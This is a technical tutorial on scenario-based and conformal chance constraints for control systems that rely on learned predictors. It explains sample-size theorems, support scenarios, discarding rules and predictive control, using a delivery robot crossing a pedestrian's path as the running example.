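# Scenario-based and conformal chance constraints for control with learned predictors

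## Chance constraints and distribution-free guarantees

The scenario approach and conformal prediction are statistical methods for bounding how often a decision made from data will fail. Control engineers use them for systems that act on a learned component, such as a robot that steers using a neural network's forecast of where people will walk. Engineers don't know the exact distribution of the forecast's errors, but they still need to quantify how often the whole system will fail. Calafiore and Campi laid out the scenario approach for control problems in the mid-2000s. Vovk and co-workers developed conformal prediction within machine learning from the late 1990s on, and control engineers adopted it much later.

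Both methods address a kind of requirement that is older than either. A chance constraint is a requirement that a condition hold with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the failure probability that the designer tolerates. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace the first optimisation problem of this type to Charnes and colleagues in 1958. In its general form the constraint reads

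P( f(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here x is the decision, ξ stands for everything uncertain, and f(x, ξ) ≤ 0 means that the decision is acceptable for that ξ. The violation probability V(x) is the probability that x fails for a new draw of ξ, so the constraint is equivalent to V(x) ≤ ε.

Chance constraints tolerate some failure because the alternative is to plan for the worst case. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) note in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* that worst-case designs tend to be overly cautious and sometimes have no solution. For example, a pedestrian can in principle step in front of a robot at any moment, so a robot that had to rule this out completely would have to stay at the kerb.

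### A robot crosses a pedestrian's path

Consider a delivery robot that has to cross a pavement while a pedestrian walks along it. The mission lasts T = 20 time steps. At step t the robot is at xₜ and the pedestrian at Yₜ, and a collision means that the two come within half a metre of each other. A predictor, trained on recordings of earlier pedestrians, forecasts the coming positions from the ones seen so far. The operator accepts a collision in at most 5% of missions. (A real operator would want far fewer, but 5% keeps the arithmetic readable.) In symbols:

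P( ‖xₜ − Yₜ‖ ≥ 0.5 for every t = 1, …, 20 ) ≥ 0.95.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) pose a problem of this form in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* and test their solution on a simulated self-driving car at an intersection full of pedestrians. The uncertain quantity ξ is a pedestrian's full trajectory of twenty positions, and each recorded trajectory is one scenario.

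The constraint above is a joint chance constraint, which sets a single probability for the whole mission. A per-step constraint bounds the collision probability at each step separately, which is much easier to handle but much weaker. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if the robot keeps its collision risk at step t below εₜ, and the twenty values εₜ add up to at most 0.05, the mission-wide risk is at most 5%. Dividing this risk equally allows 0.25% per step. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) derives the same rule in general form.

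How much Boole's inequality gives away depends on how the failures cluster, as the arithmetic for the twenty-step mission shows:

| Collision risk at each step | Mission risk if the failures all fall in the same missions | Mission risk if the steps are independent | Mission risk if no mission has two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 4.9% | 5% |

The first row shows why a per-step 95% should not be read as a mission-wide 95%. The second row shows that the safe conversion is barely stricter than necessary if the steps are independent, but twenty times too strict if failures always occur together. Pedestrians are closer to the second case, since someone who veers off unexpectedly at step 8 is probably still off the forecast at step 9. Wang and Gros attribute the caution of the per-step approach to neglecting this correlation. The caution grows with the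 length of the mission, and at 1,000 steps the rule requires 99.995% per step, which allows almost no failures.

Two methods reduce the loss from Boole's inequality. Barbosa and Löfberg let the optimiser choose the shares εₜ, so it can assign most of the allowed risk to the few steps where the two paths cross. Geng and Xie describe an exact conversion that replaces the many conditions with the worst of them, which for the robot is a single condition on the smallest gap over the whole mission. This avoids the loss entirely, but the combined condition can be harder to optimise.

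Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, found that "joint chance constraint" is used for several conditions at one step, for all steps of a planning horizon, and for the entire mission. Only the last meaning matches the operator's 5%.

### Planning with a forecast

Under model predictive control (MPC), the robot replans at every step instead of fixing all twenty moves at the start. It observes the pedestrian, forecasts the next H steps, and computes the sequence of inputs that minimizes its objective while satisfying the constraints over those steps. It applies only the first input, then repeats the process. Replanning lets the robot correct for surprises, and short-horizon forecasts are more accurate than forecasts over the full mission.

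The safety level of a plan can differ from that of the mission, because each plan covers H steps and the robot follows none of them to the end. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that a chance constraint on each time point of a predicted trajectory does not give the same level of safety for the trajectory the system actually follows. Wang and Gros (2021) note that even a policy that starts with a 95% chance of success can reach a state from which its chance of finishing safely is lower. The operator's 5% is a failure rate over missions counted from their start, and it does not hold from every state a mission may reach.

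Suppose the robot only has to stay behind the pedestrian, which makes the condition linear in the forecast error, and the error is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ. The per-step chance constraint with risk εₜ is then exactly equivalent to an ordinary constraint with an extra margin of σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − εₜ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.2 m, the margin is 0.33 m for a risk of 5% and 0.56 m for a risk of 0.25%.

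Without a known distribution there is no such formula. Real pedestrians stop, turn, or wait for the robot to pass, so the forecast errors may have several peaks and fit no standard distribution. An engineer can fit a Gaussian to the recorded errors, but the 95% then holds for the fitted curve and perhaps not for real pedestrians. Collisions come from the rare large errors, where a curve fitted to the bulk of the data is least reliable. Even with a known distribution, the joint probability is an integral over forty dimensions (two coordinates at each of twenty steps), and Geng and Xie point out that computing such integrals is NP-hard in general. The set of acceptable decisions is also often nonconvex, which makes the best one hard to find.

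For a plan fixed in advance, the fraction of recorded walks that the plan would hit is a fair estimate of V(x). But the planner chooses its plan using the recordings. Given 100 recorded walks and enough freedom, it will find a path that avoids them all, so zero collisions is weak evidence that the path will avoid the next walk. The scenario theorem accounts for this selection with a bound that depends on the number of samples and the number of decision variables.

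### What "distribution-free" leaves to assume

Both methods are called "distribution-free". *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines this to mean that the guarantee holds without assumptions about the form of the distribution, such as a Gaussian shape or smoothness. Conformal guarantees also hold at any sample size and for any predictor. A bad predictor leads to a large and possibly useless prediction region, but the stated probability remains correct.

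Distribution-free guarantees still rest on a strong assumption about how the samples were generated. Lindemann and colleagues assume that every recorded walk is an independent draw from the same distribution as the walk the robot will encounter, and that the robot's own motion does not change that distribution. Geng and Xie likewise assume a fixed distribution, though it may be unknown. Recordings from summer afternoons do not satisfy this assumption for a robot that works on winter mornings, however many recordings there are.

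Random quantities are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if they all follow the same distribution and knowing some of them does not change the probabilities for the others. Exchangeability is weaker because it requires only that reordering the quantities does not change their joint distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two binary variables, which can represent whether each of two pedestrians stops (1) or walks on (0). Both stop with probability 1/8, both walk on with probability 1/8, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 3/8. Swapping the pedestrians does not change these probabilities, so the pair is exchangeable. Each pedestrian stops with probability 1/2, but if the first stops, the second stops with probability only 1/4, so they are not independent.

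Mixtures are a more common source of such dependence. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that averaging two different i.i.d. distributions usually produces variables that are exchangeable and dependent. Suppose a coin toss decides whether all the walks, recorded and new, come from a hurried crowd or a leisurely one. The order of the walks carries no information, but observing one hurried walker makes it more likely that the next is hurried too.

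The positions within a single walk are not exchangeable, because shuffling them in time would produce impossible jumps. The unit of data is therefore the whole walk, and 200 recordings of twenty steps each count as 200 samples rather than 4,000.

### Marginal and data-conditional guarantees

Suppose that a method takes N recorded walks and returns a controller with a 95% guarantee. There are two things this can mean. A marginal guarantee takes the probability over the recordings and the new pedestrian together:

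P( the mission fails ) ≤ ε, over the random data set and the random new walk.

A data-conditional guarantee concerns the failure rate V that results from the data set actually in hand, and allows for a small probability β that this data set was misleading:

P( V ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − β, over the random data set.

*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proves that, for independent samples, the marginal failure probability equals the average of V over all data sets. If that average is 5%, V can still be much higher for individual data sets.

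For conformal prediction with i.i.d. data and no ties among the errors, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage, the probability that the region contains the new outcome, varies across data sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − ε)(N + 1) and ε(N + 1) when these are whole numbers. With ε = 0.05 and 19 recorded walks, the parameters are 19 and 1, and the probability that coverage falls below a level c is c¹⁹. About 38% of data sets therefore give a region that misses more than 5% of new walks, and about 14% give one that misses more than 10%. As the number of walks grows, the 38% rises towards one half, but the shortfalls get smaller. With 999 walks, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.7 percentage points.

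The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) checks the marginal guarantee on a robot with noisy sensors. Each of 500 trials used fresh calibration data and one new case. The target was 95%, and the region contained the true value in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of trials with calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000. These differences from the target are within the noise expected from 500 trials. But a firm that calibrates its robot once and then sends it on ten thousand missions relies on a single calibration set, so a data-conditional bound is more useful to it. Scenario guarantees are usually data-conditional and basic conformal guarantees are usually marginal, though a stricter threshold makes a conformal guarantee data-conditional when the data are i.i.d.

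Exchangeability alone is enough for the marginal guarantee but not for the data-conditional one. Suppose twenty recorded walks, exactly one of them erratic, are shuffled. The robot is calibrated on the first nineteen and then meets the twentieth, and it collides exactly when the twentieth is the erratic one. The chance of this is 1 in 20, so the marginal 5% bound holds. Given the nineteen calibration walks, however, the probability of collision is 0 if they include the erratic walk and 1 if they do not.

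### Measuring a change of distribution

Sooner or later the robot will meet pedestrians who differ from the recorded ones. Total variation distance is one measure of how much they differ. For two distributions P and Q it is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the supremum, over all events, of the absolute difference between an event's probabilities under P and Q, so moving from P to Q changes the probability of any event by at most TV(P, Q). The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

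Suppose that at a new site 97% of pedestrians behave as in the recordings and 3% behave in a new way, perhaps because they are looking at their phones. The total variation distance is then at most 0.03, so a fixed controller that collides in 5% of missions under the old distribution collides in at most 8% under the new one. The rate comes close to 8% when nearly all the new behaviour ends in a collision. The distance has to compare distributions of whole walks, because small differences at each step can add up to a large one over twenty steps.

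### Sampled constraints and calibrated regions

The scenario approach replaces the chance constraint with one ordinary constraint for each recorded walk. The robot then takes the best plan that avoids all of those walks, or all but a few that the designer has chosen to discard. Conformal prediction instead uses the recordings to measure the predictor's errors on walks held out from training. It ranks these errors and uses them to pick a threshold, which sets the size of a region around each new forecast. The planner then keeps the robot out of that region.

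## The scenario program and its sample-size theorem

The theory of the scenario approach began with convex programs, in which the average of two acceptable decisions is always acceptable. The robot's collision constraint is not convex, because one path may pass the pedestrian on the left and another on the right, and their average runs through the pedestrian. In a simpler, convex task, the robot follows the pedestrian along the pavement and tries to get as far as possible, but must stay at least half a metre behind. Its plan consists of ten speeds, each held for two of the twenty steps.

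The robot's position pₜ(x) at step t is a weighted sum of the speeds x = (x₁, …, x₁₀), so it is linear in x. If Yₜ is the pedestrian's position along the pavement, the chance constraint reads

P( pₜ(x) ≤ Yₜ − 0.5 for every t = 1, …, 20 ) ≥ 0.95.

To get the scenario program, the designer takes N recorded walks, writes out the condition inside the brackets once for each walk, and drops the probability:

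maximise p₂₀(x) subject to pₜ(x) ≤ Yₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ − 0.5 for every step t and every recording i = 1, …, N.

This is an ordinary linear program with 20N inequalities. In general notation, the scenario program minimises a cost c(x) subject to f(x, ξ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N. The tolerance ε now affects the program only through the choice of N, which Geng and Xie call the method's only tuning parameter. The plan fails too often if there are too few recordings, but a very large number makes the robot slower than the 5% tolerance requires, because the plan then has to work in almost every case.

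### Support scenarios

A support scenario is one whose removal would change the optimal solution. Most recordings are not support scenarios, because at each step only the slowest recorded pedestrian limits the robot, and many of those limits have slack. Helly's theorem on intersections of convex sets implies that a convex program in d variables has at most d support scenarios, however large N is. At most ten recordings therefore determine the robot's plan.

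This fact bounds the probability that the plan fails. If the program were solved with N + 1 walks, the N recorded ones and the one the robot is about to meet, at most d of them would be support scenarios. If the new walk is not a support scenario, deleting it leaves the solution unchanged, so the plan computed from the N recordings is safe for the new walk. The plan can therefore fail only if the new walk is a support scenario. Each of the N + 1 walks is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of failure is at most d/(N + 1).

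That is a marginal guarantee, a bound on the average of V over all data sets. In their first paper on the method, in 2005, Calafiore and Campi turned it into a data-conditional guarantee using Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its mean divided by ε. The resulting rule, N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1, is valid but impractical for small β because N grows as 1/β. In their 2006 paper on robust control design, they replaced the factor 1/β with its logarithm. Campi and Garatti found the best possible bound in 2008.

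### The Campi–Garatti theorem

Let x\* be the solution of a convex scenario program with d variables and N independent scenarios. Then

P( V(x\*) > ε ) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than d out of N independent trials succeed when each succeeds with probability ε. The theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, convexity of f in x for every ξ, a feasible program and a unique solution. Geng and Xie also state it for non-degenerate programs, meaning that the support scenarios alone reproduce the solution.

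The case d = 1 shows where the binomial sum comes from. Suppose the designer has to choose a single safety margin, the smallest that covers all N recorded forecast errors. This margin equals the largest error, and the recording of that error is the only support scenario. The margin fails with probability above ε exactly when none of the N errors fell in the top ε of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ.

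For larger d, suppose first that the program is fully supported, meaning that it always has exactly d support scenarios. Let v be the violation probability of the plan found by solving the program with only a chosen d of the N walks. These d walks are the support scenarios of the full program exactly when this plan satisfies the other N − d walks, which has probability (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ given v. Exactly one of the C(N, d) groups of d walks is the support set, so the average of (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ must equal 1/C(N, d). This holds for every N ≥ d, and the only distribution of v that satisfies all these equations is P(v ≤ z) = zᵈ. Integrating C(N, d)(1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ over v > ε with respect to this distribution then gives the binomial sum, with equality.

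The theorem is exact for fully supported programs, and V then has the same distribution whatever the pedestrians do. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) gives this as a Beta distribution with density proportional to vᵈ⁻¹(1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. When a program can have fewer than d support scenarios, the sum is only an upper bound, and the paper notes that it can be quite loose. The robot's task is probably such a case, since one pedestrian who stops early limits every later step.

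### How many recordings the robot needs

For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the designer can search numerically for the smallest N that brings the binomial sum down to β, or use a closed formula that gives a slightly larger N. Geng and Xie quote one such formula from 2009, and *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) quotes a sharper one.

| Requirement or rule | Condition on N | N |
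|---|---|---|
| Average violation at most ε | d/(N + 1) ≤ ε | 199 |
| 2005 rule | N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 | 199,999,999 |
| 2006 rule | N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2d + (2d/ε) ln(2/ε) | 2,049 |
| 2008 theorem, solved numerically | binomial sum ≤ β | 643 |
| Explicit rule of 2009 | N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) | 953 |
| Sharper explicit rule | N ≥ (1.582/ε)(ln(1/β) + d − 1) | 722 |

The increase from 643 to 953 recordings comes only from using a simple formula, whereas 199 is lower than 643 because it gives a weaker guarantee. With 199 recordings and a fully supported program, V averages 5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and 46% of data sets produce a plan that fails in more than 5% of missions. With 643 recordings, one data set in a million does. To make bad data sets that rare, the whole distribution of V has to sit well below the tolerance, and its average falls to 1.6%. A designer who wants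 to be nearly certain that the plan fails in at most 5% of missions therefore gets a robot that is usually about three times safer than required, and correspondingly slower.

Increasing the confidence by lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ raises the explicit rule's sample size only from 953 to 1,229 recordings. A stricter tolerance requires many more, because N grows in proportion to 1/ε. At ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, the rule requires about 47,600. Each extra decision variable adds 2/ε recordings, or 40 at ε = 0.05.

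A sample size based on d is sometimes larger than necessary. Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2017), in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*, show that a constraint involving only some of the variables can have no more support scenarios than the number of variables it involves. The robot's position at step 2 depends only on the first speed, so a separate 5% constraint on that step needs 270 recordings instead of 643. This reduction does not apply to the joint constraint on the whole mission, which involves all ten speeds.

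The scenario theorem uses every recording both to compute the plan and to certify it. A designer might instead hold back some recordings and test the finished plan on them. If the plan doesn't fail on any of 270 fresh walks, its violation probability is below 5% at the same confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. But if the designer has 643 recordings and computes the plan from the other 373, a fully supported plan passes this test only if all ten support scenarios of the whole collection are among those 373, which has a 0.4% chance. A test that tolerates some failures would be easier to pass but needs more walks.

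### Independent draws, a feasible program and a unique solution

Copying 65 recordings ten times each gives 650 scenarios, which satisfies the formula but produces the same plan as the original 65. Real data sets contain milder versions of this duplication, for example when the same fifty commuters account for most of the walks. Schildbach and colleagues state explicitly that the walk the robot will meet must also be independent of the recorded ones. If the walks are only exchangeable, the argument for d/(N + 1) still works, because it assumes only that their order doesn't matter, but the guarantee with confidence 1 − β can fail.

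Feasibility fails when some recording rules out every plan. For example, if the robot cannot reverse, no plan is feasible when a recorded pedestrian turns round and walks back to where the robot is standing. There is then no solution for the theorem to certify. Discarding the data set and collecting another can weaken the guarantee, since the discarded data sets may have been the informative ones. If a share p of all data sets is infeasible, the share of misleading ones among the rest can rise from β to β/(1 − p).

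If several plans are equally good, the theorem covers the one picked by a rule fixed in advance, such as the lowest first speed, then the lowest second speed, and so on. It does not cover a plan picked from the tied ones after looking at the recordings, nor does it extend to every plan that avoids all the recorded walks. Vapnik-Chervonenkis theory provides guarantees for every such plan, but Grammatico and colleagues point out that these need more samples and depend on a quantity that is hard to compute and may be infinite.

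### Why the scenarios cannot be redrawn

If the forecast errors in the single safety margin example are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, a margin of x metres fails with probability 1 − x. The largest of 59 recorded errors is below 0.95 m with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A margin set to that largest error therefore meets a 5% failure tolerance with β of about 0.05, where β is the probability that the tolerance is exceeded.

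Now suppose the operator considers any margin above 0.95 m too wide, and asks the designer to keep drawing new sets of 59 errors until the margin falls below that. This takes about 21 attempts on average, and every margin accepted this way fails in more than 5% of cases. The theorem holds for each attempt taken alone, but the stopping rule selects exactly the misleading data sets that β allows for.

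Designers can limit the loss of confidence from repeated attempts by capping the number of attempts in advance. Grammatico and colleagues prove that if a designer computes M solutions, each with confidence 1 − β, then all of them meet the tolerance with probability at least 1 − Mβ, so the designer may choose any of them. With β = 0.05 and 20 attempts, this bound is zero, and the smallest of 20 margins misses the tolerance 63% of the time. With β = 10⁻⁶, 20 attempts still give a confidence of at least 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is a good practical reason to choose a very small β. The same bound applies when a designer tries several cost functions or several numbers of speeds on one set of recordings and keeps the plan that looks best. When the attempts use fresh recordings, pooling all the recordings into one larger program is usually better.

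### Discarding scenarios

A single recording of a pedestrian who stops to tie a shoe can restrict the robot for the whole mission. The theory lets the designer drop that recording, but the guarantee is then weaker for the same number of recordings. This is because the designer sees the data before choosing which recordings to remove, and removes the ones that restrict the robot most.

In the one-variable example, suppose the designer discards the r largest errors and uses the next one as the margin. The margin fails with probability above ε exactly when at most r of the N errors fall in the top ε. The binomial sum therefore runs up to r instead of 0, so each discarded scenario counts like an extra decision variable. For general d, the bounds that Campi and Garatti and, separately, Calafiore published around 2010 run the sum up to r + d − 1 and multiply it by an extra factor of C(r + d − 1,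 r), which is 92,378 for d = r = 10. They also require the final plan to violate every discarded scenario.

Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, remove the extra factor for one procedure. The designer solves the program, discards all d support scenarios at once, solves again, and repeats. If a stage has fewer than d support scenarios, the designer fills the batch with other scenarios in an order fixed beforehand. The proof uses the fact that the discarded scenarios and those that support the final solution, r + d in total, are enough to reproduce the whole sequence of solutions. These r + d scenarios have the same role as the d support scenarios in the original theorem.

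For the robot, discarding ten recordings raises N from 643 to 1,293 under the older bound and to 962 under the batch procedure. The batch bound is exact for fully supported programs in which a discarded scenario would rule out every solution the remaining scenarios could produce. The one-variable margin is one such program.

In return, the designer gets a plan whose violation probability is closer to the permitted 5%. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that the average violation probability under the batch procedure is at most (r + d)/(N + 1). This bound is 1.6% with 643 recordings and no discards, and 2.1% with 962 recordings and ten discards. With 10,000 recordings, the designer could discard about 390, and the bound would rise to 4%.

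The batch procedure may remove some scenarios only to fill a batch, without improving the solution. The older method can remove scenarios one at a time, choosing the most beneficial each time. Romao and colleagues compared the two bounds on a production problem with ten variables and 2,000 scenarios. Their procedure improved output by about 4% at ε = 0.08 but not at all for ε up to 0.03, where the batch size limited what it could remove. They warn that the comparison depends on the problem. Discarding 100 scenarios took 11 optimisations instead of 1,101, and this saving in computation is more dependable than the gain in output.

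### Counting support scenarios after solving

All these bounds fix N before anyone has seen the data, and they assume the worst about the number of support scenarios. If the robot's plan turns out to depend on three recordings instead of ten, the designer would like credit for that. Campi and Garatti's *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* (2018) gives it. For each possible count k, the designer solves

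(β/(N + 1)) Σ C(i, k) tⁱ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, with the sum from i = k to N,

for t between 0 and 1 and sets ε(k) = 1 − t. If the program has s support scenarios, then V is below ε(s), except for a share β of data sets.

With 643 recordings and β = 10⁻⁶, three support scenarios give a bound of 3.8% and ten give 5.9%. The 5.9% bound is worse than the 5% the 2008 theorem gives for the same data, because the new bound must hold simultaneously for every number of support scenarios. A designer can compute both bounds and use the smaller, with a total confidence of 1 − 2β.

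*A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) stresses that the guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole, not to data sets with a particular number of support scenarios. Among data sets with three support scenarios, for example, the share of misleading ones may exceed β. The paper also combines the number of support scenarios with the number of failures on fresh validation walks. This can tighten the bound further, which is useful when a few extra recordings become available after the design is finished.

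Counting support scenarios also makes non-degeneracy important. Suppose the forecast errors are rounded to the nearest 10 cm and two recordings tie for the largest. Removing either one leaves the margin unchanged, so neither is a support scenario and the count is zero, even though the data fully determine the margin. With 643 recordings, the formula would return 2.6% for a count of zero and 3.0% for a count of one, but the proof does not justify using 2.6% here.

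Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) remedy this in *Scen-Opt*, a paper on a software toolbox for such problems, by counting the scenarios in the smallest list that reproduces the solution. They call this count the complexity. In the rounded example, one of the two tied recordings suffices, so the complexity is one. Their upper bound on V holds with or without degeneracy, and its defining equation is so close to the 2018 one that the robot's figures of 3.8% and 5.9% do not change.

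Garatti and Campi's *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, published online in 2019, showed that the complexity also bounds V from below. A large count is therefore evidence that the plan is risky, whereas under the earlier theorems it could have meant only that the bound was cautious. The two-sided result requires non-degeneracy. The toolbox checks the available data for violations of this condition, but Wooding and colleagues leave the final judgement to the user because no check can cover scenarios that haven't been drawn. When the count is small and the required confidence is high, the lower bound can be zero, as it is for the robot with ten support scenarios.

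Complexity also makes it possible to handle infeasibility by relaxing the constraints. The program can allow f(x, ξ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ ζᵢ with ζᵢ ≥ 0 and add a penalty proportional to the sum of the ζᵢ to the objective. A pedestrian who walks back towards the robot then increases the penalty instead of making the program infeasible. Every recording whose constraint the plan violates counts towards the complexity, so the bound on V rises with each one.

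### Programs that are not convex

The 2008 theorem uses convexity only to limit the number of support scenarios to d. Grammatico and colleagues show with a three-variable example that this limit can fail without convexity. The goal is to find the lowest point above a surface that slopes down from the centre in every direction, like the outside of a cone. Each scenario adds a tilted plane that the point must also stay above, and the planes face in N evenly spaced directions. The lowest permitted points lie where two neighbouring planes meet the cone. Removing any one plane widens the gap between its neighbours and permits a lower point, so all N scenarios are support scenarios. A bound based on the number of support scenarios then allows V to be anything up to 1.

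Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019) list two further obstacles in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*. Non-convex programs are often degenerate, and solvers usually find a local optimum instead of the global one. Even when an upper bound on the number of support scenarios can be proved, it may be far too loose. For power plant scheduling, they report that such bounds lead to sample sizes a thousand to ten thousand times larger than necessary.

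Campi, Garatti and Ramponi's *A General Scenario Theory for Nonconvex Optimization and Decision Making* (2018) avoids the limit altogether. It covers any procedure that turns scenarios into a decision satisfying all of them, including a solver that stops at a local optimum. After solving, the designer looks for a subset of k scenarios from which the same procedure returns the same decision. The bound is

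ε(k) = 1 − ( β / (N·C(N, k)) )^(1/(N − k)).

If the decision based on a given group of k scenarios has a violation probability above ε, the chance that it satisfies the other N − k scenarios is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. There are C(N, k) such groups, so the probability that at least one of them gives a decision that has a violation probability above ε but satisfies all the other scenarios is at most C(N, k)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Setting this bound equal to β/N, so that the bounds for N possible values of k sum to β, and solving for ε gives the formula.

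Adding up the probabilities in this way makes the bound much looser than necessary, and later work removed most of the excess. The upper bound that Wooding and colleagues state does not require convexity itself. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Falsone and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions that replace it. The decision must not depend on the order of the scenarios. It must stay the same when we add scenarios that it already satisfies, and it must change when we add one that it violates. For 643 recordings and β = 10⁻⁶, the two bounds compare as follows.

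| Scenarios needed to reproduce the decision | 2018 bound, any procedure | Later bound, under the three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 15.8% | 8.5% |

A robot that must choose whether to pass a pedestrian on the left or the right meets the three conditions if its solver finds the best path overall and breaks ties by a fixed rule. A local solver may not meet them, because adding a recording that the current path already avoids can still send the search in another direction and produce a different path. In that case, the designer must use the weaker 2018 figures.

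Geng and colleagues note that the only general method for finding the smallest subset is to try all 2ᴺ subsets. For non-degenerate programs, it is enough to remove scenarios one at a time and check whether the solution changes. A subset that is larger than necessary still gives a valid but looser bound, so a designer can stop searching once the bound is tight enough.

Berger and Jungers avoid the search when a robot repeatedly solves similar problems. They measure the violation probability of each past solution, fit a Beta distribution with a free parameter in place of d, and read the required N from the fitted curve. One test problem is to find a path with 100 intermediate points around moving obstacles. It has 200 coordinates and only 20 sampled obstacle positions, so a bound based on the number of variables would be useless even if the problem were convex. They prove that the method converges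 only when the complexity is the same in every run. The method also needs an estimate of the violation probability at each step, which can take many extra samples.

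## Scenario programs inside predictive control

In predictive control, the robot solves a new scenario program at every step, with N scenarios of the next H steps. The scenario theorem applies to each program separately, provided the program does not depend on the scenarios drawn for it. The robot's current state is part of the program, so the scenarios must be independent of that state.

Reused scenarios break this condition because they have already influenced the inputs that brought the robot to its current position. Suppose the robot can wait at any of several spots on a pavement and picks one that nobody crosses in any of its scenarios. At the next step, the same scenarios again show nobody there, even if the spot is busy. If it is busy, fresh scenarios would probably show people crossing it.

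Reusing one set of sampled forecast errors can leave a robot with an above-average failure rate, even when the state plays no role. A safety margin set to the largest of 19 sampled errors fails 5% of the time on average across sets, but 38% of sets give a margin that fails more often. A robot that keeps one set for its whole working life keeps that set's failure rate. If it draws 19 new errors at each step, good and bad sets average out, and its long-run failure rate settles at 5%.

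Fresh scenarios leave two problems. Bounding the risk of a plan does not bound the risk of the closed-loop trajectory, which is the one the robot drives as it replans. The program may also have no solution at some step, even if it had one at the previous step, because the scenario approach does not by itself guarantee recursive feasibility.

### Violations averaged over time

Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, prove a bound for the closed loop by asking for less. Let Mₜ be 1 if the system breaks its constraint at step t and 0 otherwise. They require only that the expected share of steps in violation stay below ε:

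E[ (M₁ + … + M_T) / T ] ≤ ε.

The systems are linear with convex constraints, and the disturbances are independent across time steps. Given the past and the newly drawn scenarios, the violation indicator Mₜ equals 1 with probability Vₜ, the violation probability of the first predicted state. Averaged over the new scenarios, Vₜ is at most ε whatever state the system has reached. Expectations add even when the violations are dependent, so the expected share of violations over T steps is also at most ε. A martingale argument shows that, with probability 1, the long-run share of violations is at most ε as well.

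Only the first predicted state matters here, since the system never carries out the rest of the plan. That state depends only on the first input, so with m input variables per step, its constraint has at most m support scenarios, however long the horizon is. The average of Vₜ is then at most m/(N + 1), and N = m/ε − 1 scenarios are enough to keep it at or below ε. A robot that follows a pedestrian and chooses one speed per step needs 19 scenarios for a 5% bound, whereas the plan with ten speeds needed 199 for the same kind of average bound.

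Schildbach and colleagues test the controller on a simulated system with two states, two inputs and a horizon of five steps. Both states have to stay above 1 in at least 90% of steps. The formula requires 19 scenarios per step, and over 10,000 steps the system violated the constraint 9.87% of the time. They estimate that earlier scenario-based controllers need about 400 scenarios and violate the constraint about 0.05% of the time, roughly 200 times less often than allowed. Counting all ten planned inputs instead of the first two would have raised the requirement from 19 to 99. Most of the remaining difference comes from the earlier methods requiring high confidence at every step.

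The controller can also draw more scenarios and discard the r most restrictive ones before choosing a plan. The results below are for the same system.

| Scenarios discarded per step | Scenarios drawn per step | Steps in violation | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 9.87% | 3.78 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 702 | 7.37% | 3.75 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1,295 | 8.06% | 3.72 | 0.42 |
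| 500 | 5,723 | 8.74% | 3.68 | 0.37 |

With 300 times as many scenarios, the mean cost falls by less than 3%, but its standard deviation falls by almost a third. A controller with 19 scenarios reacts to any outlier it draws, and discarding scenarios makes it steadier. The violation rates below 10% probably come from the extra combinatorial factor in the older bound on discarded scenarios. Without that factor, the bound would be (r + 2)/(N + 1), or 7.4%, 7.9% and 8.8% for the three cases, close to the measured rates. When Schildbach and colleagues constrained the two states separately, at 5% and 10%, the factor was 1 and added no conservatism. With 100 discards for each constraint, the violation rates were 4.95% and 9.93%.

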